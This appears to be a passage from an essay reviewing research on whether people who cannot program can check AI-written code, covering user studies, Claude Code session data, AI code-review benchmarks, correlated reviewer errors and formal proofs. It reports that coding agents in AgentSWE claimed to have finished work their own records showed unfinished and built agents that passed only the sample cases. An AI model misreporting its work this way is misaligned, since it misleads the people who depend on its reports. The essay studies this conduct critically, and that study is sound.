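The second case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in early 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had posted that he "didn't write one line of code" for it, SecurityBrief UK reports. The security company Wiz found the database key in the site's JavaScript. It is normal for the key to be there, but the database lacked the row-level rules that should limit what the key can be used for, so anyone who had it could read and change everything (Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*). The exposed data included 1.5 million access tokens (codes that let software act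 as a particular user), 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents, according to TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook is a security disaster*. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of hearing from Wiz.

Schlicht could have found the problem with one request. Wiz queried the database without signing in and got back access tokens, according to Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails*. A protected database would have returned an error or an empty list, and anyone can tell those from access tokens. As with the $1 order, the hard part is knowing that a stranger can query the database without going through the website.

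Reading the code might not have helped him either. The key in the JavaScript looks alarming but is harmless when the database has rules, and a reader could check every line of the site without noticing that the rules were missing. He would have had to know to look for them.

We can't tell from two cases how often unread code has holes like this, since nobody writes a report about an app that turned out to be safe. Programmers who write their code by hand also leave databases open. But the cases do show that an app can be unsafe even if many people have used it without trouble. Moltbook's users were also running ordinary trials, and no number of them would have exposed the missing rules.

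Someone who understands this defect could write a test for everyone else to use. The instructions would be to copy the key from the page, request the customer table without signing in and confirm that nothing comes back. The shop owner could follow them, or give them to an agent, without knowing why they work. She would still need tests for her own shop's rules, such as whether warehouse staff may see customers' phone numbers. She knows better than a programmer who should see the numbers, but she has to realize that a direct request can still return them when the page hides them.

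## How well people who cannot program check AI-written code

The shop owner's knowledge of her business protects her customers only if she thinks to use it when checking the program an agent gives her. Very few researchers have tested how often people without programming skills find the mistakes in AI-written code. More have measured how often they end up with a working program, but that doesn't show whether they can check one. The owner may get a sound checkout because the agent is good, and still be unable to tell it from one that lets a customer pay $1 for $120 of goods.

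### Eight flawed analyses

Virk and Liu (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data at work at least monthly, and none had professional experience in programming or data science.

The participants read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical TV company. An AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, had written and run the code for each analysis and then explained its methods and results in ordinary language. Participants saw only the explanations. Virk and Liu had corrected any explanation that misdescribed the code, and they knew of at least one flaw in every analysis.

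The participants had good reason to be suspicious, because a highlighted note on each task warned them that the AI often made mistakes, some of them possibly hard to notice. They had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, the participants didn't find any flaw consistently. All ten missed some of the flaws that Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning that overlooking them could lead a company to make a bad decision. In one task, the AI had to work out how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. In another, it looked for the mix of spending and other factors that would maximize sales, but considered only levels the company had already tried. Nobody objected, although spending more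 on advertising than ever before is an obvious idea for a marketer. Most participants also failed to notice that the AI had explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays.

Finding these flaws doesn't require reading code or knowing much statistics. Virk and Liu observed that participants criticized what an analysis contained more often than what it left out, and tended to discuss the method in general terms instead of examining each step. For example, a marketing associate praised the idea of "pitting two models against each other" without asking whether the better one performed well.

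The explanation gave the winning model's error as about 133,936,095, a number hardly anyone could interpret. It is a mean squared error, the average of the squares of the model's forecasting errors. A manager could compare its square root, about 11,600, with a normal week's sales to judge whether the forecasts were useful. A chief marketing officer complained, reasonably, that there was nothing to back up the results and "we're just supposed to trust" them.

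Participants found many real flaws, and 72% of these involved technical content. Some of their other criticisms were mistaken. For example, a real estate manager thought the AI should have set aside more data for testing its model than for training it. Virk and Liu don't report a false alarm rate. Every analysis in their study was flawed, so they couldn't have measured how often people reject a sound one.

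### Clearer explanations

Virk and Liu then tried to make the flaws easier to see. They thought long paragraphs might hide the AI's decisions, or that readers might accept a decision because they couldn't think of another. They recruited 18 more people with similar backgrounds and gave them new AI answers to the same tasks, broken into clear steps. For half the tasks, each decision also came with two plausible alternatives.

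The pricing flaw was that the AI had tested a single price. Eight of nine people who saw only the steps noticed it, compared with five of ten in the original survey. But only four of nine noticed it when the steps came with alternatives. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between eight of nine and five of ten about one time in seven. The answers had also changed, so the steps may not explain all the difference.

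Steps made no substantial difference to whether people found any other flaw. On four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, though not the flaws that the alternatives pointed to. The alternatives may have encouraged them to think harder about the whole analysis. On three other tasks they found fewer, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical. Virk and Liu call the evidence of a possible benefit early, which seems right.

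Llama 3.1 70B is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes. This would change how many flaws readers encounter more than how well they can find them, and people could miss a larger share if the remaining flaws are subtler. However, the participants were judging somebody else's data for a small payment, and a manager who has to defend a forecast to her boss may study it more carefully.

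The study also had no comparison group of programmers or data analysts, so it can't show that a lack of programming skill caused the misses. Programmers make similar mistakes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) had 86 Python programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about what should be true in a program. When the assertions were incorrect, the programmers judged them accurately only 49% of the time.

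Older research on spreadsheets suggests that people tend to accept the values they see. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites studies in which spreadsheet users were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Seeing a spreadsheet produce any values made them more confident in it.

This is a particular problem for data analysis, because running the program reveals little. A shop owner can find a broken checkout button by clicking it, but can't tell a bad sales forecast from a good one just by looking at the number. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* warns that in medical research, too, an AI's analysis can look plausible but contain errors of method that a nonexpert cannot see.

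### Students who built apps without seeing the code

Apps with buttons and menus are easier to judge. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) asked 100 students in Zurich to build small web apps by giving instructions to Claude Sonnet 4. The students could try out each app in a preview but never saw its code. They had sample apps to copy or extend, including a meal planner that had to keep a weekend's meals within a budget and nutritional limits. One sample had deliberately meaningless labels so that the AI couldn't guess from them what the app should do.

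One of the researchers then scored the apps feature by feature, without knowing who had built them. The average score was 45% of the maximum. The students also took a computer science test, a general reasoning test and a writing test in which they explained a technical concept to a non-expert. The computer science test had 12 questions on definitions, tracing code and completing code, and used a notation that was not a real programming language.

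Students with higher computer science scores tended to build better apps (r = 0.39), and so did better writers (r = 0.29). In a random pair of students, the one with the higher computer science score would have built the better apps about 63% of the time, and the better writer would have done so about 59% of the time. The two scores together account for about a fifth of the variation in app quality.

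General ability could explain part of these correlations. After the researchers controlled for the reasoning test, the correlation with computer science fell to 0.28 and the one with writing fell to 0.19, which could be due to chance. Greater familiarity with AI doesn't seem to explain the results, since students who were heavier users of language models built slightly worse apps.

Knowing computer science may have helped students break an app into parts and describe each one precisely, as Thorgeirsson and his colleagues suggest. An independent expert graded the students' prompts, and students with better prompts tended to build better apps (r = 0.48). Knowing computer science may also have helped students choose good tests, but the researchers didn't score how students tested their apps. It couldn't have helped anyone read the code, because the code was hidden.

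Everyone in the study had completed an introductory computer science course and had used AI for programming, so the results are weak evidence about people who have never programmed. The study compared people with more training to people with less, and did not measure the effect of taking a first course, which could matter more than anything learned afterwards or hardly at all.

The scores also don't measure how well students could recognize a faulty app. Several students ran out of time close to a correct solution. A student who knew that the meal planner ignored the budget but had no time to fix it would have received the same score as one who never noticed. The researchers could have distinguished these cases by asking each student at the end which features worked.

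### Success in 400,000 sessions

Much larger figures come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and tried to infer the user's occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary. It managed this for about 70% of sessions. People outside software did nearly as well as those in it:

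| Outcome | Software occupations | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 30% | 26% |
| Verified success, sessions that produced code | 34% | 29% |
| At least partial success, sessions that produced code | 89% | 88% |

A session counted as a verified success if the model judged from the transcript that the user had done what they set out to do, and there was at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or a commit or pull request that matched the work. The model also considered users' statements that they had got what they wanted. Many successful sessions leave no hard evidence, so the low rates of verified success don't mean that most sessions failed.

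In the shop example, the agent writes the discount code and four tests, all four pass, and it commits the change. The owner tries a $120 basket, sees $108 and thanks the agent. Under these rules, the discount would very probably count as a verified success, even if the server still charged whatever total the customer's browser sent.

A commit shows only that somebody saved the code, and tests can miss faults, especially when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other AI agents from a written requirement, with a few sample cases to test against. The agents they built often fit the sample cases but failed on cases the coding agents hadn't seen. Some of the code looked complete but did nothing when it ran, and the coding agents reported finishing work that their own records showed was unfinished.

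The gap in sound code could therefore be much larger than the five-point gap in verified success. Suppose that 10% of the software workers' verified successes contain a serious hidden defect and 40% of the other users' do. Out of 100 coding sessions in each group, about 31 of the software workers' would then produce sound code, but only 17 of the others', and Anthropic's figures would be the same. These percentages are invented, and the real difference in defect rates might be close to zero. Across all sessions, users made only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, so if programmers rarely look at Claude's choices, their code may contain the same defects as everyone else's. Anthropic couldn't observe whether people later used the code or threw it away.

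A person's occupation also doesn't reliably show whether they can program. Scientists and financial analysts often write code at work, and Claude Code began as a tool for programmers, so it probably attracts people who know some programming whatever their job. The 26% success rate is for people whose job isn't software, so the rate for people who can't read code could be quite different.

Managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, slightly above software workers. Managers may be good at giving instructions, but Anthropic points out that they may also be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied, which makes a success easier to verify.

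These results appear to conflict with those from Zurich, where training in computer science made a clear difference, because the two studies measured different things. In Zurich, everyone built the same apps, and an outsider judged how well each feature worked. In Anthropic's data, people chose their own projects, and the model rated each session against the user's own goal. The shop owner might ask for a simple checkout and be happy with it, while an engineer asks for one that also survives a server failure. Anthropic's analysis is better evidence that people outside software often get something they consider a success, while the Zurich study is better evidence that training helps people get a program right, though it can't establish that the training was the cause.

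### When domain expertise replaces coding skill

Anthropic found a larger difference between people who seemed to understand their task and people who didn't. A model rated each user from novice to expert at their task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about the language Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she specified exactly which rules a Python script must apply to the accounts and noticed that it handled the end of the month incorrectly.

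Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the other users. These comparisons are between sessions with the same kind of work, a similar estimated value and users in the same broad occupation group. Most of the difference was between novices and intermediate users, which suggests a working knowledge of the subject is enough to get most of the benefit.

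Anthropic concludes that success with Claude depends more on knowing a domain than on being able to write code. An accountant is a persuasive example, because she knows what the books should look like and can see when they don't balance. But Anthropic's rating of expertise doesn't separate knowledge of a subject such as accounting from technical knowledge. The user in Anthropic's example of an expert shows deep knowledge of the program's code and technical setting. Some of the advantage Anthropic attributes to domain expertise could therefore come from programming skill.

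The expertise rating also comes from the same transcript as the judgment of whether the user succeeded. Catching Claude's mistakes makes a user look like an expert and makes success more likely. So the rating reflects both how well the user checked the work in that session and what they knew beforehand.

That helps explain why Virk and Liu got such a different result. Their participants had domain expertise, in that they worked in marketing and used its data, but most didn't think of holidays when they read about peaks in sales. A marketer who made the same oversight in a Claude Code session would probably have received a lower rating. So domain expertise may help people who apply it, even if many who have it don't.

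People may apply their knowledge of a subject more readily to a concrete result than to a description of a method. An accountant who sees a balance that is wrong by $40 knows where to look. The marketers had to connect what they knew about holidays with a paragraph about statistics, and several said they would have preferred charts or actual figures.

The accountant can also find the right answer another way, by working through a month's accounts by hand. A marketer can't do the same for prices, because nobody knows in advance which price will maximize a company's sales, but she can invent data with a known answer. One of the eight analyses was about what drives growth over several weeks, but the AI had compared each week's sales only with the same week's marketing. She could ask an agent to make up sales figures in which every advertisement raises sales two weeks later, and then run the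 analysis on them. If the analysis didn't detect the effect, she would know, without understanding the statistics, that something was wrong. However, she would first have to suspect that the AI had ignored the delay.

Someone else can also check the work. In *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges*, Ma and Ji (2025) had graduate students use language models to enter contests on Kaggle, a website that scores solutions to data problems. The students did little of the programming themselves, yet their entries often came close to the best human ones. They didn't have to judge whether their solutions were good, because Kaggle scored them. Most people who ask an agent to analyze their company's data have no outside score like this.

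### What vibe coders say they check

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, with equal numbers calling themselves non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups tended to agree that AI-written code was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. They did not differ significantly in how strongly they believed it could look correct while hiding deeper problems.

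About 45% of professionals said they always checked AI-written code before using it. The only people who said they never checked it were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to respond to an error by writing another prompt instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the AI's code. Their median agreement with a statement about giving up for this reason was 4 on a five-point scale, compared with 2 among professionals.

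Writing another prompt can be a sensible response to an error, but only if the person notices it. In all three groups, people typically agreed that they ran the code once to see whether it worked. Scientists have similar habits. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of researchers' accounts of using AI for code mentioned running it, while only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% review by another person. Less experienced programmers rated the tool's ability above their own, which gives them a reason to accept its answer when they are unsure.

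Fawzy and his colleagues also asked how much code people wrote without AI. Those who wrote more said they checked AI-written code more often and were less likely to reprompt instead of debugging. Once the researchers accounted for this and for experience with vibe coding, whether someone was a non-developer or a professional no longer predicted either habit. This is weak support for the premise that people keep the skill of finding faults by writing code, because careful people may prefer to write more of their own code, and the survey didn't test whether anyone's checks caught errors.

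Some of the non-developers could probably program a little. About 46% said they never wrote code without AI, but roughly half did at least occasionally. The researchers could compare 96 people's answers with ones they had given four weeks earlier, and 25 of those people had put themselves in a different group the first time. The survey may therefore understate how much professionals differ from people who can't read code at all.

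### A teacher's school-trip app

A person who writes a careful specification and tests patiently can find many faults without reading code. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes an app for managing school trips that Cristina Mancas built in Romanian. She is a primary-school teacher with a master's degree in educational management and no background in software development, though she is a skilled user of database apps. Her co-author, Christian Mancas, is a computer scientist who had made her earlier apps.

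She wrote most of the specification, including class sizes, pupils' ages and who could join each trip. He added four technical requirements, mainly about how the database should link and display its records. Google AI Studio built the app in about seven minutes. They then spent more than 24 hours testing it. She tested how the app behaved, and he examined the database, its queries and the exported backup.

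They found a long list of faults:

- The calendar didn't allow birth dates before 2013, but a user could type in any date, including one in the future.
- After a user corrected a pupil's birth date, the displayed age stayed the same.
- The app accepted a trip in the year 1.
- In a table of totals for each trip, the headings were one column away from the right numbers.
- The list of pupils who hadn't paid on time included everyone who had signed up for a trip.

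According to Google AI Studio's summary of the app, the rules about birth dates and ages were in place. Someone who trusted the summary, or tried only the calendar, would have believed this.

A teacher could find all five faults by using the app, and someone who knows how schools work would notice several of them more easily. The faults are good evidence that people with domain expertise can do much of the checking when the results are visible and they have time to test. But twenty-four hours is long compared with the roughly four hours Christian Mancas took to build a comparable app himself, although his would have needed testing as well.

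Mancas and Mancas conclude that AI coding tools can give non-programmers the apps they need without expert help. Their project doesn't establish this, because a computer scientist helped specify and check the app. He also found things that the non-programmer might not have thought to look for. For example, he found two tables in the exported backup that were missing from the app's list of its own tables.

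The specification was for a program that one person would use at a time, but they published the app on the web, with records of invented pupils, so that several people could test it. Their list of faults doesn't cover whether a stranger could read or change the records. A school would need to know that before entering real children's names and birth dates.

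## Whether AI reviewers and proofs can replace a person who understands the code

The teacher who built the school-trip app had a computer scientist to look for faults she might not have thought of. If an AI reviewer could do his job, premise 2 of the argument (that people must catch some of the errors in AI-written code) would be false for projects like hers. Most experiments so far measure how many known faults an AI reviewer finds, and sometimes how often it objects to sound code, but they don't follow teams' programs in live use.

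### From OpenAI's critic to review agents

AI reviewers were outperforming some paid human reviewers by 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to point out problems in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and wrote down what was wrong. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then spent about 50 minutes on each review, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. The people inserting the bugs had tried to choose ones that an AI critic sometimes missed, which if anything made the test harder for the AI.

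Raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where ChatGPT had made the errors itself. But CriticGPT reported some bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. To help in this way, a person has to be able to tell real bugs from imaginary ones.

Today's review agents can search a whole project. Yang, He and colleagues tested them in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) on CRBugBench, a benchmark published in October 2026 and built from the history of 98 open-source projects. Each of its 1,000 tasks is an old pull request containing a bug that people eventually found and fixed. In half the tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half, somebody noticed it only afterwards. The agent gets the project as it stood at the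 time, is not told there is a bug, and lists its findings with the most serious first. Three AI models then vote on whether any finding matches the known bug.

Claude Opus 5's top five findings included 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, found 47.7%, and models newer than Opus 5 are already out.

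People seem to do much worse, at 50%, but that figure is not a measured human rate. Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed, so the human score had to be 50%. With three caught bugs for every missed one, it would have been 75%. The reported 82.1% for people and Opus 5 together follows from the same choice, since people catch all of one half by construction and the model catches 64.2% of the other:

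```
0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821
```

Removing the people would lower this to 71.9%, because Opus 5 misses about a fifth of what they caught. This is decent evidence that AI review adds a lot to human review without making it redundant. But the calculation holds only if people would review just as well after seeing the AI's list. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues but no more serious ones.

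The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found, and it doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review. At most one or two of them would describe the known bug, and the score doesn't depend on whether the others were real.

On 800 further tasks from two very large private programs, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in those programs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. To catch the others, a reviewer has to know about the rest of the program, such as the shop's separate phone app.

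### Faults that have already passed the tests

An AI reviewer can catch nearly all buggy code when the functions are short. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, 300 small Python programs and told it what each was supposed to do. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs, so its true miss rate on such programs is probably below 2.4%. It also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 18.2%.

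Some of those false alarms may have been justified. Farrag later found real defects in 79 of the study's programs that an audit had passed as correct, and often found them because a reviewer had objected to the program. Correcting the labels lowered the false alarm rate for six other models in the study from 16.0% to 5.9%.

A November 2026 experiment on larger programs had a much worse result. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels marked 55 as wrong. Opus 5.5, at its highest tested effort setting, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. Every other combination of model and effort accepted more of the wrong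 changes.

The most likely explanation for the gap between 0% and 45% is that tests had already removed the easy faults from the Django changes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) found something similar with small functions that passed the tests supplied with the task but failed hidden ones. A single AI review caught 10.7% of these faulty functions. Eight reviews by the same model together caught 30.0%, but they also objected to 16.0% of the sound functions. A team that runs its tests before review should therefore expect miss rates closer to Dong's than to Farrag's.

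But the 45% may be too harsh. An AI model re-examined the Django changes and judged that for 32 of the 55, the original request didn't require what the stricter test checked, so a reviewer may have been right to accept them. Excluding them leaves only 23 wrong changes, too few for a precise rate.

Nor can an agent reliably find the faults in its own work. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 real changes that had introduced a defect which developers repaired later, typically after about three months. They gave agents the original task and checked whether the new code did the job and also avoided the later defect. Some agents then reviewed and revised their own code:

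| Model | Did the task, before self-review | Did the task, after | Also avoided the defect, before | Also avoided the defect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 68.4% | 24.5% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 69.8% | 18.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 57.1% | 17.0% | 18.4% |

Self-review prevented more of the later defects but also broke working code. Patel and colleagues chose only changes in which the human developers had let the defect through, so the developers automatically scored zero. The agents' low scores therefore don't show that agents are worse than people.

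The agents mainly had trouble noticing the defects. When someone described the defect to them, five models fixed it 91% of the time on average. So a person who can say what might go wrong could help an agent a great deal, even without knowing how to fix it.

Agents that search for bugs also tend to find different ones from those that people fix. The benchmark *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, October 2026) took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best agent found 20.8% of them. But in samples of the agents' findings, AI judges considered about 85% to be real bugs, and a human grader mostly agreed.

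The agents reported more errors in arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a kind of input it was supposed to accept. In the shop, an agent might report that the total is wrong for a negative number of lamps while customers complain that the checkout rejects gift cards. Maintainers' fixes are an imperfect guide to what matters, because maintainers can only fix what somebody reports or notices. But Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least ten years. An owner who receives thousands of such findings needs a way to decide which few affect her customers.

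### Why a second AI may miss the same faults

A second AI reviewer helps only as far as it catches what the first one missed. Suppose an agent makes 100 faulty changes, and each of two AI reviewers misses 30. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 30% of the 30 the first one missed, and 9 faulty changes get through. If the second misses 60% of those 30 because it has similar weaknesses, 18 get through. If both reviewers miss exactly the same changes, all 30 get through.

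Real AI reviewers seem to fall somewhere between missing errors independently and missing all the same ones. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work, ten of them code. Claude Opus 4.6, in a fresh session, found 56 errors and missed 94, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64 and missed 86. If their misses were independent, they would have had about 54 in common (94 × 86 ÷ 150), but they had 65.

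Using a second model still helped. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. This may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A program matched all the findings to errors, and Song did not check the matches by hand.

Some overlap in errors is unavoidable, because some problems are hard for everybody. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Out of a million test inputs, 429 caused at least two of the 48 agent-written programs to fail, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.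 Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Majority voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the versions. Both experiments concern writing code, but a model that misreads a requirement when writing may well misread it when reviewing.

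Better models or larger panels of AI reviewers won't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that this happens more often with more accurate models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which did not test code review, nine AI judges were about as informative as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

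Reviewers are especially likely to share a mistake when none of them knows the rule the code breaks. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted one fault in each of five functions from specialized fields and had four AI tools each review every function five times. One function broke a medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury can't be the principal diagnosis, and none of the 20 reviews caught this. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Google's Gemini caught this every time, while Claude's reviews all stated that the swapped values were correct.

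These were only five functions, chosen to be obscure. But a small shop's refund policy may be even more obscure, since nobody has published it. The owner can deal with this without programming by giving the AI reviewer her policies in writing. In one of Zietsman's earlier trials, descriptions inside the code happened to state the rules, so the AI could compare the code with them.

### When reviewers disagree or object to sound code

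Suppose one AI reviewer warns that the shop's server charges whatever total the customer's browser sends, and another approves the code. A programmer could settle the disagreement by reading the code. The owner can't, but she can treat it as a sign that the change needs more checking. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports that panels of AI judges erred at a higher rate when their votes were close. But agreement doesn't prove the code is safe, because only 199 of the 569 errors occurred on close votes.

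The owner can better settle the matter by asking the reviewer that raised the warning to demonstrate it. The reviewer should name an input, explain what the shop ought to do with it, and run the current program on it. Here, the reviewer would place the $1 order for $120 of goods, and the owner could see from the charge whether the warning was right.

Anyone who relies on an AI reviewer's demonstration of a bug must make sure that it runs the original program. In Farrag's logs, the Codex agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. Such a run can show that the corrected version works, but not that the original was broken.

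False alarms could take up much of the time of someone who relies on an AI reviewer. If 10 of 100 changes are faulty and the reviewer makes mistakes at the rates measured for the Codex agent, it will reject all 10 faulty changes and about 16 sound ones, so about three in five of its rejections will be mistaken. Accepting every suggested fix could also break sound code. When Farrag's six other AI reviewers rejected programs labelled correct and proposed a fix, 17.5% of the fixes failed the tests or didn't run.

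Some warnings are hard to demonstrate. A reviewer may warn that the design will make next year's changes expensive, or that two orders could interfere with each other once a month. The owner then needs advice from someone who understands the program, and she can leave out the feature until she gets that advice.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof can show that code meets a precise specification without anyone needing to trust a reviewer. Someone writes the specification in formal logic, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the code satisfies it. A proof checker, a program that applies fixed rules of logic, then accepts or rejects each step. Even if an AI writes many bad proofs, they do no harm because the checker rejects them.

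For the discount rule, the specification might be:

```
for every subtotal s, in whole cents:
    if s ≥ 10000, then total(s) = 0.9 × s, rounded down
    if s < 10000, then total(s) = s
```

The proof has two cases. When *s* is at least 10,000, the corrected code takes the discount branch and returns 90% of *s*, rounded down. When *s* is smaller, it skips that branch and returns *s*. Every basket falls into one of these cases, so the proof covers even those that nobody would have thought to test. The original code, with `>` instead of `>=`, cannot be proved correct because it returns 10,000 when *s* is exactly 10,000, and the specification requires 9,000.

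Writing the specification also shows that the owner's sentence didn't say how to round. Ten percent off $100.05 leaves 9,004.5 cents, and no card company can charge half a cent. If the specification left out the words "rounded down", no program that charges whole cents could meet it, so the proof would fail and somebody would have to choose a rounding rule.

Proof can also produce a kind of false alarm, because an AI may fail to find a proof for correct code. Proving code correct also takes a lot of work. Experts spent years on the proofs for the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, two of the best-known examples. And a proof about the shop's code usually holds only if the database, the payment company's system and the processor work as described.

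### Who can judge the specification

A proof shows only that the code does what the specification requires, so it won't reveal a mistake in the specification. If an AI misreads a discount for spending "$100 or more" and writes `s > 10000` (in cents) in both the specification and the code, the checker will accept the proof, even though customers who spend exactly $100 will still pay full price.

The owner can catch this mistake without learning logic. A tool can use the specification to calculate totals for example amounts, such as $99.99, $100 and $100.01, and she can compare them with what she wants. The tool should do the calculation mechanically, since an AI that translates the formula back into English could repeat its original misreading.

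Examples help less with rules the specification leaves out. The specification above doesn't mention returns, so a program can be proved to meet it and still let a customer keep the discount after returning most of her order. This is the refund problem that a shop manager may see at once.

Anticipating the $1 order requires knowing how people attack web shops. The function that calculates the total may be provably correct even though the server never uses it. To rule this out, the specification must also require the server to charge the total it calculates from the shop's own prices, whatever total a message contains. The owner could understand that requirement without reading code.

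So a complete specification for even this small rule requires domain expertise and some knowledge of how software fails. The two can come from different people. As with tests, an expert could write the security requirements once for many shops, and each owner would add her own rules.

There is some reason to doubt that either programmers or non-programmers judge specifications well. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment did poorly with incorrect assertions, which are small pieces of specification, and Virk and Liu's marketers tended to overlook what an analysis left out. Omissions are the harder problem, and AI reviewers have trouble with them too. Dong's first three groups of reviewers never objected to 57 of the faulty functions, and two AI raters judged that the specifications for 44 of these hadn't settled what the function should do.

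An AI can help by asking about cases that the owner hasn't mentioned. When Patel and colleagues told agents to consider details missing from the task, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task and avoided the later defect 31.6% of the time, up from 18.4%, and Opus 5 did so 32.5% of the time, up from 24.5%. Sonnet 5's rate fell slightly. These agents had to guess the right behavior, but the shop's agent could ask the owner whether a customer who returns part of an order keeps the discount.
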